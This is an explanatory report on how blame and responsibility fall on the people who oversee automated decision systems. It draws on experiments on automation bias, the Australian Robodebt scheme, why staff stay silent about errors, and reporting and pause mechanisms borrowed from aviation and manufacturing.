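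In the first experiment, the average rating with an AI partner was 48, just below the middle of the scale, so the ratings do not show that people hold the human mostly responsible. All four experiments used invented scenarios set in a bank, so participants had nothing to lose by accepting blame.

Whether a professional disagreed with the AI can also affect blame. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had more than 1,300 US adults act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73 per cent when the AI had found it. The cancer case showed a similar pattern. Telling jurors how often the AI's alarms were false lowered the 73 per cent figure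 in the brain-bleed case to about 49 per cent.

Overseers may need only a little choice to feel responsible. In the drone experiment *Don't blame me*, 274 participants faced ten emergencies. An AI blocked all but six, four, two or one of the possible actions as unsafe, depending on the participant's group. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those in any other group, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

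The people with one option also decided fastest and most accurately, because the AI never blocked the right answer when an emergency had one. People in every group could reject all the actions, but they rarely did. An employer could therefore make a process safer by removing an overseer's choices, but it could then hardly claim that the overseer was in charge.

A fifth set of results shows people shifting blame to the machine. *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes research by Boston Consulting Group in which more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals checked the same document, which contained several errors. The researchers told one group that a human employee had written it, another that an AI tool had, and a third that a named AI "employee" had. The third group found fewer errors, felt less accountable and blamed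 the AI for mistakes. They were also more likely to ask a colleague to check its work.

#### Why blame moves in different directions

The experiments made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, and a human colleague is much easier to blame than software. The Boston Consulting Group researchers included two versions of AI and found that a name and a job title made the AI easier to blame.

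How free each party seems to be to choose may explain much of the remaining difference in blame. People blame an overseer more if the AI looks like a tool that follows its settings, and less if the AI has left her only one option. A name and a place on the organisation chart may make software seem more like a person with its own judgement. This explanation is incomplete, because Nyilasy and colleagues also described their AI as a team member, and the blame still moved towards the human.

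People also judge themselves differently from a colleague. In the fourth experiment, participants rated a colleague called Jo at 64 when she worked with an AI, but themselves at 56 in the same position. So if the insurer named its claims system Clara and introduced it as a colleague, the reviewer might check its work less carefully, while customers and managers would still blame the reviewer for the result.

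Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that organisations should use people's complaints about AI to find out what went wrong. A complaint that someone cannot understand how a system reached its answer suggests a lack of transparency. A complaint that "the system wouldn't let me do otherwise" suggests that the organisation has taken away too much of the person's authority. A complaint that the system should never have allowed an outcome suggests that the system has broken a shared moral standard. Killoran and Park also warn against treating the AI as responsible, because this would shield the people who designed and deployed it. Their article is an opinion piece, and nobody seems to have tested whether sorting complaints this way finds the right cause.

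### How office work creates crumple zones

In an office, staff can take on this responsibility long before anything goes wrong. Marta Choroszewicz, a researcher at the University of Eastern Finland, spent two and a half years observing work on AI in two Finnish organisations. She studied three cases of generative AI tools for administrative and front-line public work, and identified five mechanisms that turn users into moral crumple zones:

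1. **Organisations assume that a person will oversee the tool and answer for the result.** This settles who is liable before anyone has asked whether the person can do the checking.
2. **Staff test immature tools that come with friendly descriptions.** The phrase in the Finnish cases was "sparring buddies", which suggests a partner to practise with more than a product that works.
3. **Users have to learn by trial and error.** The work of finding out where the tool fails falls to them.
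4. **Users know little about how the tool was developed.** They therefore have little basis for predicting its mistakes.
5. **The output is persuasive even when it is wrong.** Users have to stay on guard all the time.

A caseworker who uses an AI tool to summarise a file might receive a fluent page that leaves out a child's allergy. Nobody has a reason to look closely at the tool whether or not she notices, because her manager can say that staff are responsible for checking if she misses the omission, and the tool gets credit for a good summary if she corrects it.

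Fieldwork in two organisations can show how this happens but not how common it is. A related study by the University of Eastern Finland and Aalto University suggests why such tools may stay in use. It found that public-sector projects often continued more because their supporters' justifications made them hard to stop than because the tools worked well.

### Whether accountability improves checking

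An employer might think that blame keeps people alert, even if it is sometimes unfair. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this with students on a simulated flight task. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Answering only for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have the same benefit.

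Telling people that they are responsible seems to do less, and it had no significant effect in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment with a hiring dashboard. In a 1998 study of professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that those who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that imposing accountability from outside did not help. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so an employer can't assume that making staff feel accountable would make them more careful.

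It also matters who will hear the explanation. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the psychological research and concluded that accountability encourages careful thought only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know beforehand that they will have to explain how they reached a decision, and they must not know which answer the listener prefers, because they tend to give that answer if they do.

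Staff often know which answer is safer for them. The mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI than on one who had made the same mistake as the AI. A radiologist who fears being sued therefore has a reason to follow the AI whenever it reports a problem, even if she thinks it is a false alarm. The experiment tested jurors, so it shows why radiologists might agree with the AI to protect themselves, but not that they do. Htin describes a similar bind for social workers, who may face blame for ignoring the data if they override a risk score, and for enforcing bias if they follow it.

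The claims reviewer has the same motive if her manager investigates every wrong override but hears about only one in ten of the errors she accepts. To avoid trouble, she should override only when she is at least 91 per cent sure that the system is wrong. In the earlier example, a missed error costs 20 times as much as a wrong override, so overriding is better for customers and the insurer together whenever the chance of an error is above about 5 per cent. When the chance is between about 5 and 91 per cent, she protects herself by accepting the system's decision, even though overriding would be better for them.

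The insurer can reduce this pressure by having someone with no stake in the system review a sample of her claims, including those where she agrees with the system as well as those where she overrides it. The reviewer should ask which documents she opened and what she made of them before learning whether her decision was right, because a careful decision will look careless to someone who already knows it turned out badly.

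### A method for assigning responsibility

Investigators often start with the last person who touched the decision. It is better to ask who could have prevented the harm, with what power and with what information:

1. **Start the timeline when the organisation bought or built the system.** A timeline that starts with the reviewer's click will leave out most of the decisions that mattered.
2. **Mark every point where a different action would have prevented or reduced the harm.** Include actions that nobody took, such as a test after an update.
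3. **For each point, name the people who could have acted.** Record what they were able to do, what they knew or could easily have found out, and how much time they had.
4. **Test whether another person would have done the same.** Give the file to several colleagues among their ordinary work, with the same screen and the same time limit.
5. **Give each finding to someone who can fix the problem.** A finding that only names the reviewer usually leads to a reminder to be careful.

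The table applies this to different failures at the insurer.

| Failure | Who could have prevented it | With what power | With what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system often misreads handwritten receipts | Provider | Retrain the system or warn its customers | Its own tests and reports from insurers |
| An update causes new errors | Provider and insurer | Announce the change; retest before using it | A list of changes and a set of claims with known answers |
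| The reviewer has 72 seconds for a check that takes four minutes on average | Insurer's managers | Hire staff or send her fewer claims | The time a proper check takes and her hit rate |
| Her screen leaves out the document that shows the error | Whoever chose what the screen displays | Add the document | Reports from reviewers |
| She spots an error but her supervisor blocks the override | Supervisor | Approve the override | Her written reason |
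| She has enough time, sees that a receipt contradicts the system, and accepts anyway | Reviewer | Override the recommendation | The receipt in front of her |
| Wrongful refusals continue for months | Insurer's managers | Check finished claims and stop the system | Appeals and random samples |

The reviewer is mainly responsible in only one of these rows. Even in that case, the investigator should find out whether she feared a reprimand for overriding the system, because then her manager would share the responsibility.

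When several people could have prevented a failure, one legal principle is to ask who could have done so most cheaply. Htin applies this principle to AI, along with a formula US judges sometimes use, under which a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The reviewer can't check all 400 claims properly, because that would take her almost 27 hours a day. Her employer, the insurer, could hire three more people and, on the earlier figures, save far more than their wages.

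One weakness of the formula is that it compares total costs, so someone has to decide whether a family's winter without a kitchen counts for as much as the insurer's money. It also does not excuse a person for ignoring an easy precaution because someone else could have taken an easier one.

Several parties can be responsible for the same failure, and one party's responsibility does not reduce another's. In Tempe, the operator could have prevented the crash by watching the road instead of her phone. Uber's engineers could have designed the system to track a person who crossed away from a crosswalk, or to brake hard to reduce an impact. Its managers could have kept the second operator or watched the recordings. Arizona could have required a safety plan before allowing the tests. The AI bears no responsibility because it cannot answer for its actions. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate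 Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) takes a similar view of AI in public offices, treating it as an agent without moral status that is used by a network of people who have moral status.

Comparing a reviewer with her colleagues is probably the most useful step and the easiest to skip. If nine out of ten colleagues catch the error on the same screen in the same 72 seconds, the investigator has good reason to ask what went wrong for her that day. If only six do, missing it was an ordinary result of the job as the insurer designed it, and dismissing her would change very little because her replacement would have the same time limit.

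## Why staff stay silent about automated decisions

Months before anyone complains, a claims reviewer may notice that the system wrongly refuses some claims with handwritten receipts. She may correct the refusals she catches but tell nobody who could get the fault fixed. She may fear the reaction, expect nothing to change, or doubt that she is right.

### Fear, futility and doubt

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) explains that people who admit a mistake or ask for help risk looking incompetent. If those watching decide on promotions, pay or assignments, speaking up can also cost an employee money. The benefit usually goes to someone else, such as a customer the employee will never meet.

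Edmondson suggests that people are likely to reveal a mistake if they believe their team will not reject them and can do something useful with the information. So a reviewer with a kind manager may still keep quiet if her last three reports went to the provider and nobody replied.

Her doubts about her own judgement may be reasonable too. On the earlier figures, only about one in five of her overrides is right. If she also thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone would act on a report, reporting a single claim has a one in 50 chance of achieving anything. But it would take her ten minutes to write and might draw a remark about being slow.

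She would have a much stronger case if she reported a pattern, because about half her overrides on handwritten receipts are right. But she can't know this unless someone tracks her overrides and tells her which were right.

### Why better teams reported more errors

Edmondson came to this subject through an unexpected result. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes her 1996 paper of the same name, which tested whether well-led hospital units make fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit.

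Edmondson also sent a questionnaire to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. Units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Error rates were also higher in units whose staff rated the unit's performance more highly, with a correlation of 0.76.

Her explanation was that the better units were more willing to report errors, and two further results support it. Errors that the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, while errors that also appeared in the charts correlated at 0.31, which was not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one exception, this ranking closely matched the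 error rates.

According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake said she felt treated like a naughty two-year-old. Managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

The study can't show that open units are safer, because it covered only eight units and nobody knows how many errors each one actually made. Another study gives some reason to think they are. Infection Control Today's *patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk* reports that nursing teams whose managers acted on what they said about safety reported more errors and made fewer treatment errors.

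Edmondson's 1999 study covered 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. She asked 427 members whether their team held mistakes against people and whether it was safe to take a risk there. She also asked about what she called learning behaviour, which was how often the team sought feedback, discussed errors and looked for better ways to work. Managers outside the team who received its work also rated its learning behaviour, as well as its performance.

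In Edmondson's study, psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in learning behaviour when team members described that behaviour, and about 35 per cent when outsiders rated it. Teams that reported more learning behaviour also received better performance ratings from outsiders. After Edmondson controlled for learning behaviour, safety had no significant effect on performance. This fits the idea that safety helps a team mainly by letting its members deal with problems openly.

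The evidence on futility is weaker. Members' confidence in what their team could achieve helped to predict outsiders' ratings of its learning behaviour, but it did not predict members' own ratings once Edmondson controlled for psychological safety.

She measured everything at about the same time, so handling mistakes well may have made teams feel safe. The teams also made and sold furniture, which is very different from supervising an algorithm. But the study found large differences in psychological safety between teams in the same company, so a good average in a staff survey could hide a team that is afraid to speak up.

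### Why a low number of reports can be a bad sign

The number of reports a manager receives depends on what staff notice and say as well as on what goes wrong:

reports = errors × share that staff notice × share of those that they report

The insurer's system makes about 160 wrong recommendations in 20 working days, and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of them, or 96. If she reports a quarter of those, her manager receives 24 reports. If a new manager then tells her to be less negative and she reports only one in 20 of the mistakes she catches, the number falls to about five. The provider could show the insurer a chart in which reported faults are down by 80 per cent, although the system makes as many mistakes as before.

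A rise in reports is just as easy to misread. If a better manager persuades her to report half of what she catches, the number of reports doubles to 48, and her team appears to have a worse system than neighbouring teams. Managers who get into trouble over high numbers will soon learn to prefer teams that report less.

A low number of reported errors is reassuring only if a random sample of rechecked claims also shows that errors are rare. If the sample suggests 160 errors a month and nobody has reported any, the insurer has a problem with staff not noticing or not reporting errors, as well as with the errors themselves.

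### What an automated system adds

An automated system can repeat the same mistake many times while each person supervising it sees only a few cases. Suppose a fault causes an insurer to wrongly refuse one claim in 2,000. If 100 reviewers each check 100 claims a day, the fault affects five customers a day, or about 1,200 a year. Each reviewer sees one of these errors about once a month and probably takes it for a one-off. Meetings may not help much. Edmondson cites research showing that groups mostly discuss what their members already know in common.

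The reviewer also has nobody to ask. If a colleague had refused the claim, she could ask them why. But the people who could explain the system's refusal work for another company, and her manager may know no more than she does.

In one respect, staff should find a machine's mistake easier to report than a person's, because they don't have to embarrass a colleague. But staff who report a fault that has existed for months also reveal that they approved some of its results. The nurses in the hospitals Edmondson studied had a similar reason to keep quiet about their own errors.

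An official claim of accuracy makes a staff member's doubts seem less credible. If the provider says the system is right 98 per cent of the time, a manager can treat each example she brings as one of the other 2 per cent. Her examples may all be real errors without contradicting the figure. The error rate for a particular group of customers would be better evidence, but she usually can't work it out from her own queue.

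Managers may also have a stake in whether the system works. A report of a serious fault will harm a manager who persuaded the board to buy the system and promised it savings. Staff can usually tell when a manager hopes to hear that a project is going well.

### Robodebt

All of these pressures were present in Robodebt, which used a simple automated rule and no machine learning. Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare, while a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined how the scheme began and why it lasted so long.

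#### How averaging created debts

Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the Commission's description of how Robodebt worked. The department compared the income people had declared with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the person had to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the computer divided the employer's figure equally among the fortnights in the period and recalculated their benefit.

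The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging annual income worked only for people with steady incomes. Suppose, with simplified rates, that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the computer calculates that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. A 10 per cent penalty would bring the total to A$6,435, almost all of the A$6,500 she received.

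Before Robodebt, compliance officers usually looked at the person's file and could ask employers for details. They occasionally averaged income, often with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier.

The department had evidence of the problem before it started. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure does not show how large the differences were, but after seeing it, no one should have treated an averaged debt as proof.

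#### What front-line staff saw and said

After a manual version of the robodebt scheme began in July 2015, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, saw that it did not gather the information needed to establish whether a debt existed. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and the compliance help desk, then her assistant director and director. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her warning that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed and were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act."

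The online version began that July. In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the department's most senior official, emailed staff to say that the way the department assessed income and calculated debts had not changed. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor knew this was wrong and wrote back to tell Campbell that someone had misled her. The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

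Another long-serving employee went to a journalist that month. Self Employed Australia's extracts show that this employee listed specific faults, including income the system counted twice and payments it should have left out. Staff also had instructions not to check the system's results against evidence that the person being assessed or their employer had already provided. They were worse off than the Polish job-centre clerks, who had formal permission to correct the computer.

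Less than 15 minutes after hearing of the allegations, the minister dictated a response that did not address the incorrect debts. The department publicly called the allegations incorrect but also introduced a manual check, which the Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the allegations were true.

Other staff had similar concerns. Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, describes anonymous submissions from workers who said that they and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal. *Opinion piece by Melissa Donnelly, National Secretary Community and Public Sector Union* quotes a worker who said that "we all tried to tell them". These workers chose to speak after the scheme had failed, so we can't tell from their accounts how many of their colleagues had objected at the time. Macdonald notes that some public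 servants told the Commission they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left.

#### How the warnings disappeared

Warnings also came from lawyers, policy staff, consultants and the scheme's own trial. The table shows what happened to these warnings, based on the Attorney-General's Department's summary.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to early 2015 | Social Services staff advised that averaging conflicted with the law | Human Services removed references to averaging from the proposal, and Cabinet read that the way of assessing income would not change |
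| 2015 | In a trial with 2,600 people, about 60 per cent did not respond, so a full scheme would rely heavily on averaging | A manager stopped the written briefing for the department's head |
| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging | Campbell told staff to stop preparing it, the Commission found |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the scheme's legality | Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then gave a false account of how Human Services had responded to it |
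| 2017 | The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report | Campbell decided that PwC should not deliver it, the Commission found |

Fear affected people well above the front line. One official told the Commission about a fear of giving "bad news" to the head of the department. The Commission concluded that the department's chief lawyer had not recommended independent advice because she knew senior executives did not want it. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) places much of the responsibility on heads of legal teams who did not pass on their staff's doubts.

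Pressure for savings helped to sustain this. Self Employed Australia's extracts show that senior managers judged success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. Throughout 2016, briefings to the minister reported these successes but left out staff concerns and faults in the system.

The department also said that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, which made the scheme look accurate. But someone who didn't answer a letter could receive an averaged debt, so the figure counted some of the scheme's mistakes as successes. Judging naviHealth's predictions by discharge dates that its staff had worked to meet has the same weakness.

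#### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Heavy public criticism began by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Commission was aware that a number of people with alleged debts had died by suicide. Those deaths sometimes led to a review of the individual case, but not of the whole scheme.

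The Commission blamed the culture at Human Services for the failure to confront the scheme's basic flaws. It recommended that the agency consult front-line staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback. That requires somewhere to send a concern and someone obliged to answer it. SBS reports that a later inquiry into officials' conduct found that senior leaders were intimidating and that people in the workplace often saw criticism as a delay to government policy. The inquiry also found that Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times and her successor, Renée Leon, 13 times.

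Staff silence only partly explains Robodebt. Taylor repeatedly warned the right people in plain words. Encouraging her to be braver would have changed nothing, because the warnings stopped with managers who had reasons not to pass them on. Others who saw this could reasonably conclude that speaking up was pointless.

Robodebt is an extreme case, and people study it because it failed. Managers also receive warnings that turn out to be wrong, and one disaster can't show how often they should act on warnings. But the officials had their own analysis and legal advice as well as Taylor's emails.

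The rule was also easy to challenge, because anyone with a payslip and a calculator could show why an averaged debt was wrong. The claims reviewer can't check her system's reasoning as easily, so she will probably find it harder than Taylor did to persuade a reluctant manager.

### Surveys of fear and silence about AI

Recent surveys cover more workplaces, but they mostly measure things other than error reporting. *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm, 56 per cent of whom used AI tools at work. Each extra point on a scale of psychological safety went with 30 per cent higher odds of using AI. For an employee with an average chance of using it, that would be a rise from about 56 to 62 per cent. Among those who already used AI, psychological safety did not predict how often or how long they had used it.

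The survey covered one firm at one point in time, so it can't show that feeling safe caused people to try AI. It also provides little evidence about oversight. Employees who feel safe may start using a tool sooner, but nobody counted the errors they noticed or reported. The safety scale included a statement that team members raise concerns about plans and decisions, so Reich and colleagues measured speaking up as part of safety and did not test whether safety leads to it.

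*The dark side of artificial intelligence adoption* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) links AI adoption to employee depression through psychological safety and ethical leadership. If introducing AI makes people feel less safe, it could plausibly discourage them from speaking up just when an employer most needs to hear about faults. However, the study's outcome was depression, and it did not test whether staff stayed silent.

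The most relevant survey is from Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28 per cent of employees had seen an AI tool at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation, while 90 per cent of executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns.

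These figures deserve some caution because Writer may benefit from publicity about badly managed AI. The survey of 2,400 people included executives as well as employees, and it asked how people felt, not what they did when they saw a problem. The gap between executives and staff is also less stark than it looks, since an executive who thinks staff are generally comfortable could be right about most of them even if three in ten feel unsafe.

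The people who feel unsafe still matter, especially if they are the ones who see the errors. If fear were equally common among employees who had and had not seen harmful output, about 8 per cent of all employees would have seen some and felt unable to report it. Fear may be more common among witnesses, because they have something to report, or less common, if some of them reported it without trouble. HRreview's account does not show which is true.

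Worry about losing one's job may add to the fear. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis reports Gallup surveys in which US workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it only a few times a month or year. This fear was less common among people who felt respected at work. The claims reviewer might keep quiet to avoid seeming opposed to AI, a risk Writer's report also raises. Or she might report every error she finds to show the insurer still needs her. Gallup's figures do not show which is more likely.

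Few studies directly measure whether staff speak up about an AI system's errors. A direct test would place the same fault in many people's work and count how many noticed it, how many corrected it without comment and how many told someone who could fix it. An insurer that already plants errors in claims to test its reviewers could collect these figures fairly cheaply. It would have to give reviewers time to report the errors before revealing which claims were tests, because they won't report a fault they know their employer planted.

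## Setting up ways to raise concerns and get them answered

Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt reached the head of her department, and the scheme ran for almost three more years. An insurer that wants its claims reviewer's warnings to have more effect should settle these points before she has anything to report:

1. **What counts as a concern.** Staff can report anything about the system that might harm a customer or hide an error, and they don't need proof.
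2. **Who receives it.** A named person with no savings target for the system reads every report, and a named deputy covers absences.
3. **What protects the person who reports.** The insurer does not discipline anyone for an honest mistake that she reports promptly.
4. **Who may pause the system.** Any reviewer can hold one type of claim until the end of the next working day. Only the recipient can extend the hold or lift it early.
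5. **How fast a reply is due.** The recipient decides about the hold by the next working day and gives a reasoned answer within five.
6. **How the reporter learns the outcome.** The recipient tells her directly what the check found and what will change, or why nothing will.
7. **Where to go if the line manager is the problem.** Reports do not pass through the line manager, and a second contact outside the claims department takes complaints about the first.

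The deadlines are a judgement. Most of the other rules have some evidence behind them, largely from aviation and hospitals.

### Small complaints and serious harm

Staff often notice a fault first as an annoyance, such as a tool that works fast but never gives its reasons. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcomings behind reported harm in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They used a language model to identify which of 1,256 incidents from a public database of AI failures happened at work and what tasks were involved. They then compared each system's behaviour with what workers who knew those tasks said they would want.

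In 179 of the 214 incidents that could be matched to a task, the system had a trait that workers did not want and that seemed to contribute to the harm. The most common mismatch was a system that gave basic answers when workers wanted precise ones.

One of their examples is Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers, which judged drivers mainly on punctuality and dismissed them with little human involvement. Some lost their work because of traffic or bad weather. Reasons for the system's decisions might have shown someone that a driver was stuck in a queue. Human resources staff in the survey wanted a system for analysing employment data to be explainable and open to challenge. The complaint "It doesn't give reasons" is therefore about more than the interface, even if it sounds like a request for a nicer screen.

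The study compares survey answers with news reports, and nobody checked whether staff at those workplaces had complained beforehand. It also looked only at incidents, so it can't show how often the same mismatch does no harm. If most workplace systems are too basic for the people who use them, most incidents will involve such a system, whatever caused them.

Even so, it is a good reason to accept minor complaints. The claims reviewer should be able to report two similar errors, a change after an update, a document missing from her screen, or a quota that leaves no time to check. A form asking for two sentences and the claim numbers would take her two minutes.

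### A recipient outside the chain of command

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

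The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. It decided that people would report more freely if the reports went to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA began taking reports in April 1976. Its analysts read each one and remove anything that could identify the people involved. If a hazard seems serious, they send an alert to an organisation that can act on it. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

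The scheme is confidential but not fully anonymous. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, so an analyst can ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof that the person reported, without keeping a copy. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

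NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the scheme has prevented. It says the reports contributed to several safety measures, including the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight.

A similar scheme for US railways, which NASA runs with the Federal Railroad Administration, provides a little more evidence about harm. Midway through an evaluation of one unnamed railway's pilot site, the Federal Railroad Administration (2012) reported that the site moved 31 per cent more wagons between incidents caused by human factors, which means about 24 per cent fewer such incidents for the same traffic. Discipline cases also fell. But this was one site, and other changes there may have helped. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers one of the country's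 largest railways, but it examines how the company set up its scheme, not whether accidents fell.

The insurer can copy NASA's independence more easily than its confidentiality. It could send reports to someone in the risk department instead of the manager who bought the system. But if only one person checks handwritten claims, removing her name from a report about them will not hide who wrote it, so she needs protection that doesn't depend on anonymity.

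### Protection for people who report

The FAA offers pilots and others limited immunity. If someone breaks a rule, it can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found a violation by that person in the previous five years.
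- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have.

The FAA cannot use the report itself against the person who filed it, although it can act on information it gets from other sources. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

The insurer would have to change the five-year condition. A pilot may go years without breaking a rule, but the reviewer misses about three errors a day, so she would lose her protection almost at once. The ten-day limit is more useful because it rewards her for reporting a mistake while the insurer can still correct it.

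Aviation also shows that people may report less when they lose confidence in such protection. Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007) says that freedom of information law forced it to reveal the contents of safety reports in 1997. It received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In the Netherlands, prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers after a Boeing 767 had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. The court did not punish them, but Moxon writes in FlightGlobal that controllers' incident reports then fell by 50 per cent.

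Denmark changed its law in 2001 to make reporting mandatory, confidential and free from prosecution. A paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, described a clear improvement in reporting after two years. Because the law changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the immunity contributed to the improvement. The figures also count reports rather than dangerous events, so they aren't evidence about harm.

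#### Where to draw the line

Airlines and hospitals use the term "just culture" for rules that separate honest error from recklessness. A common version has three categories. If the reviewer misreads a date at the end of a long day, that is human error, and the insurer should support her and look at her working conditions. If she has stopped opening attachments because her quota leaves no time, that is at-risk behaviour, and her manager should coach her and fix the quota. If she accepts 200 claims unread so that she can leave early, knowing that some families will suffer, that is reckless and may deserve discipline.

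A manager who set the quota has a reason to call skipped attachments reckless, so someone outside the department should classify the behaviour, preferably with a staff representative. That person should first find out whether colleagues under the same quota also skip them.

The Danish and Dutch cases suggest that fear of exposure or prosecution reduces reporting. They do not show that sorting mistakes into three categories prevents harm, and there is little evidence that it does.

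### The power to pause

A reviewer who overrides a recommendation protects one customer. If the same fault affects others, someone also has to be able to stop the system from making that kind of decision. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues describe an AI system that made decisions about sending engineers into the field. It produced false positives, and the staff responsible for it were "unable to turn off the bot".

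Toyota's factories are the best-known model for such a power. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the two can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. Kazuhiro Mishina reported in a 1992 Harvard Business School case study that a typical worker at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line.

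The cord is probably useful partly because pulling it is an ordinary way to ask for help. A worker who could only shut down the whole factory would hesitate much longer. But Toyota introduced the cord along with many other practices, so we can't tell from the company's reputation for quality how much the cord contributed.

The insurer can make a pause similarly small by letting the reviewer hold one type of recommendation, such as refusals based on a handwritten date, while everything else continues. This works only if the software lets staff switch off one type of recommendation, which the insurer should check before buying it. Someone also needs to settle the held claims by hand, or claimants will face long waits instead of wrong refusals.

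The person who lifts the hold should not have a savings target that depends on the system. Otherwise, a manager under pressure to meet that target can restart the system five minutes after a reviewer stops it, without finding the fault.

### Replies that reach the reporter

A reviewer who reports a concern needs to know that someone read her report, as well as that it arrived. Linda Connell, then director of NASA's aviation reporting scheme, said in an InvestigateWest article that a team of about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days. She also said that funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept reaching record highs.

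The insurer should plan for the same problem. If staff send 15 concerns a week and each takes half an hour to read, check and answer, the recipient needs seven and a half hours a week. Someone who has to fit this around a full-time job will soon fall behind, and staff will notice the delays.

Managers should also decide beforehand how to react if reports increase. NASA received over 100,000 safety reports in 2023 and called the increase a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. It also issued 52 per cent more alerts than in 2020, which suggests that the extra reports were not all trivial.

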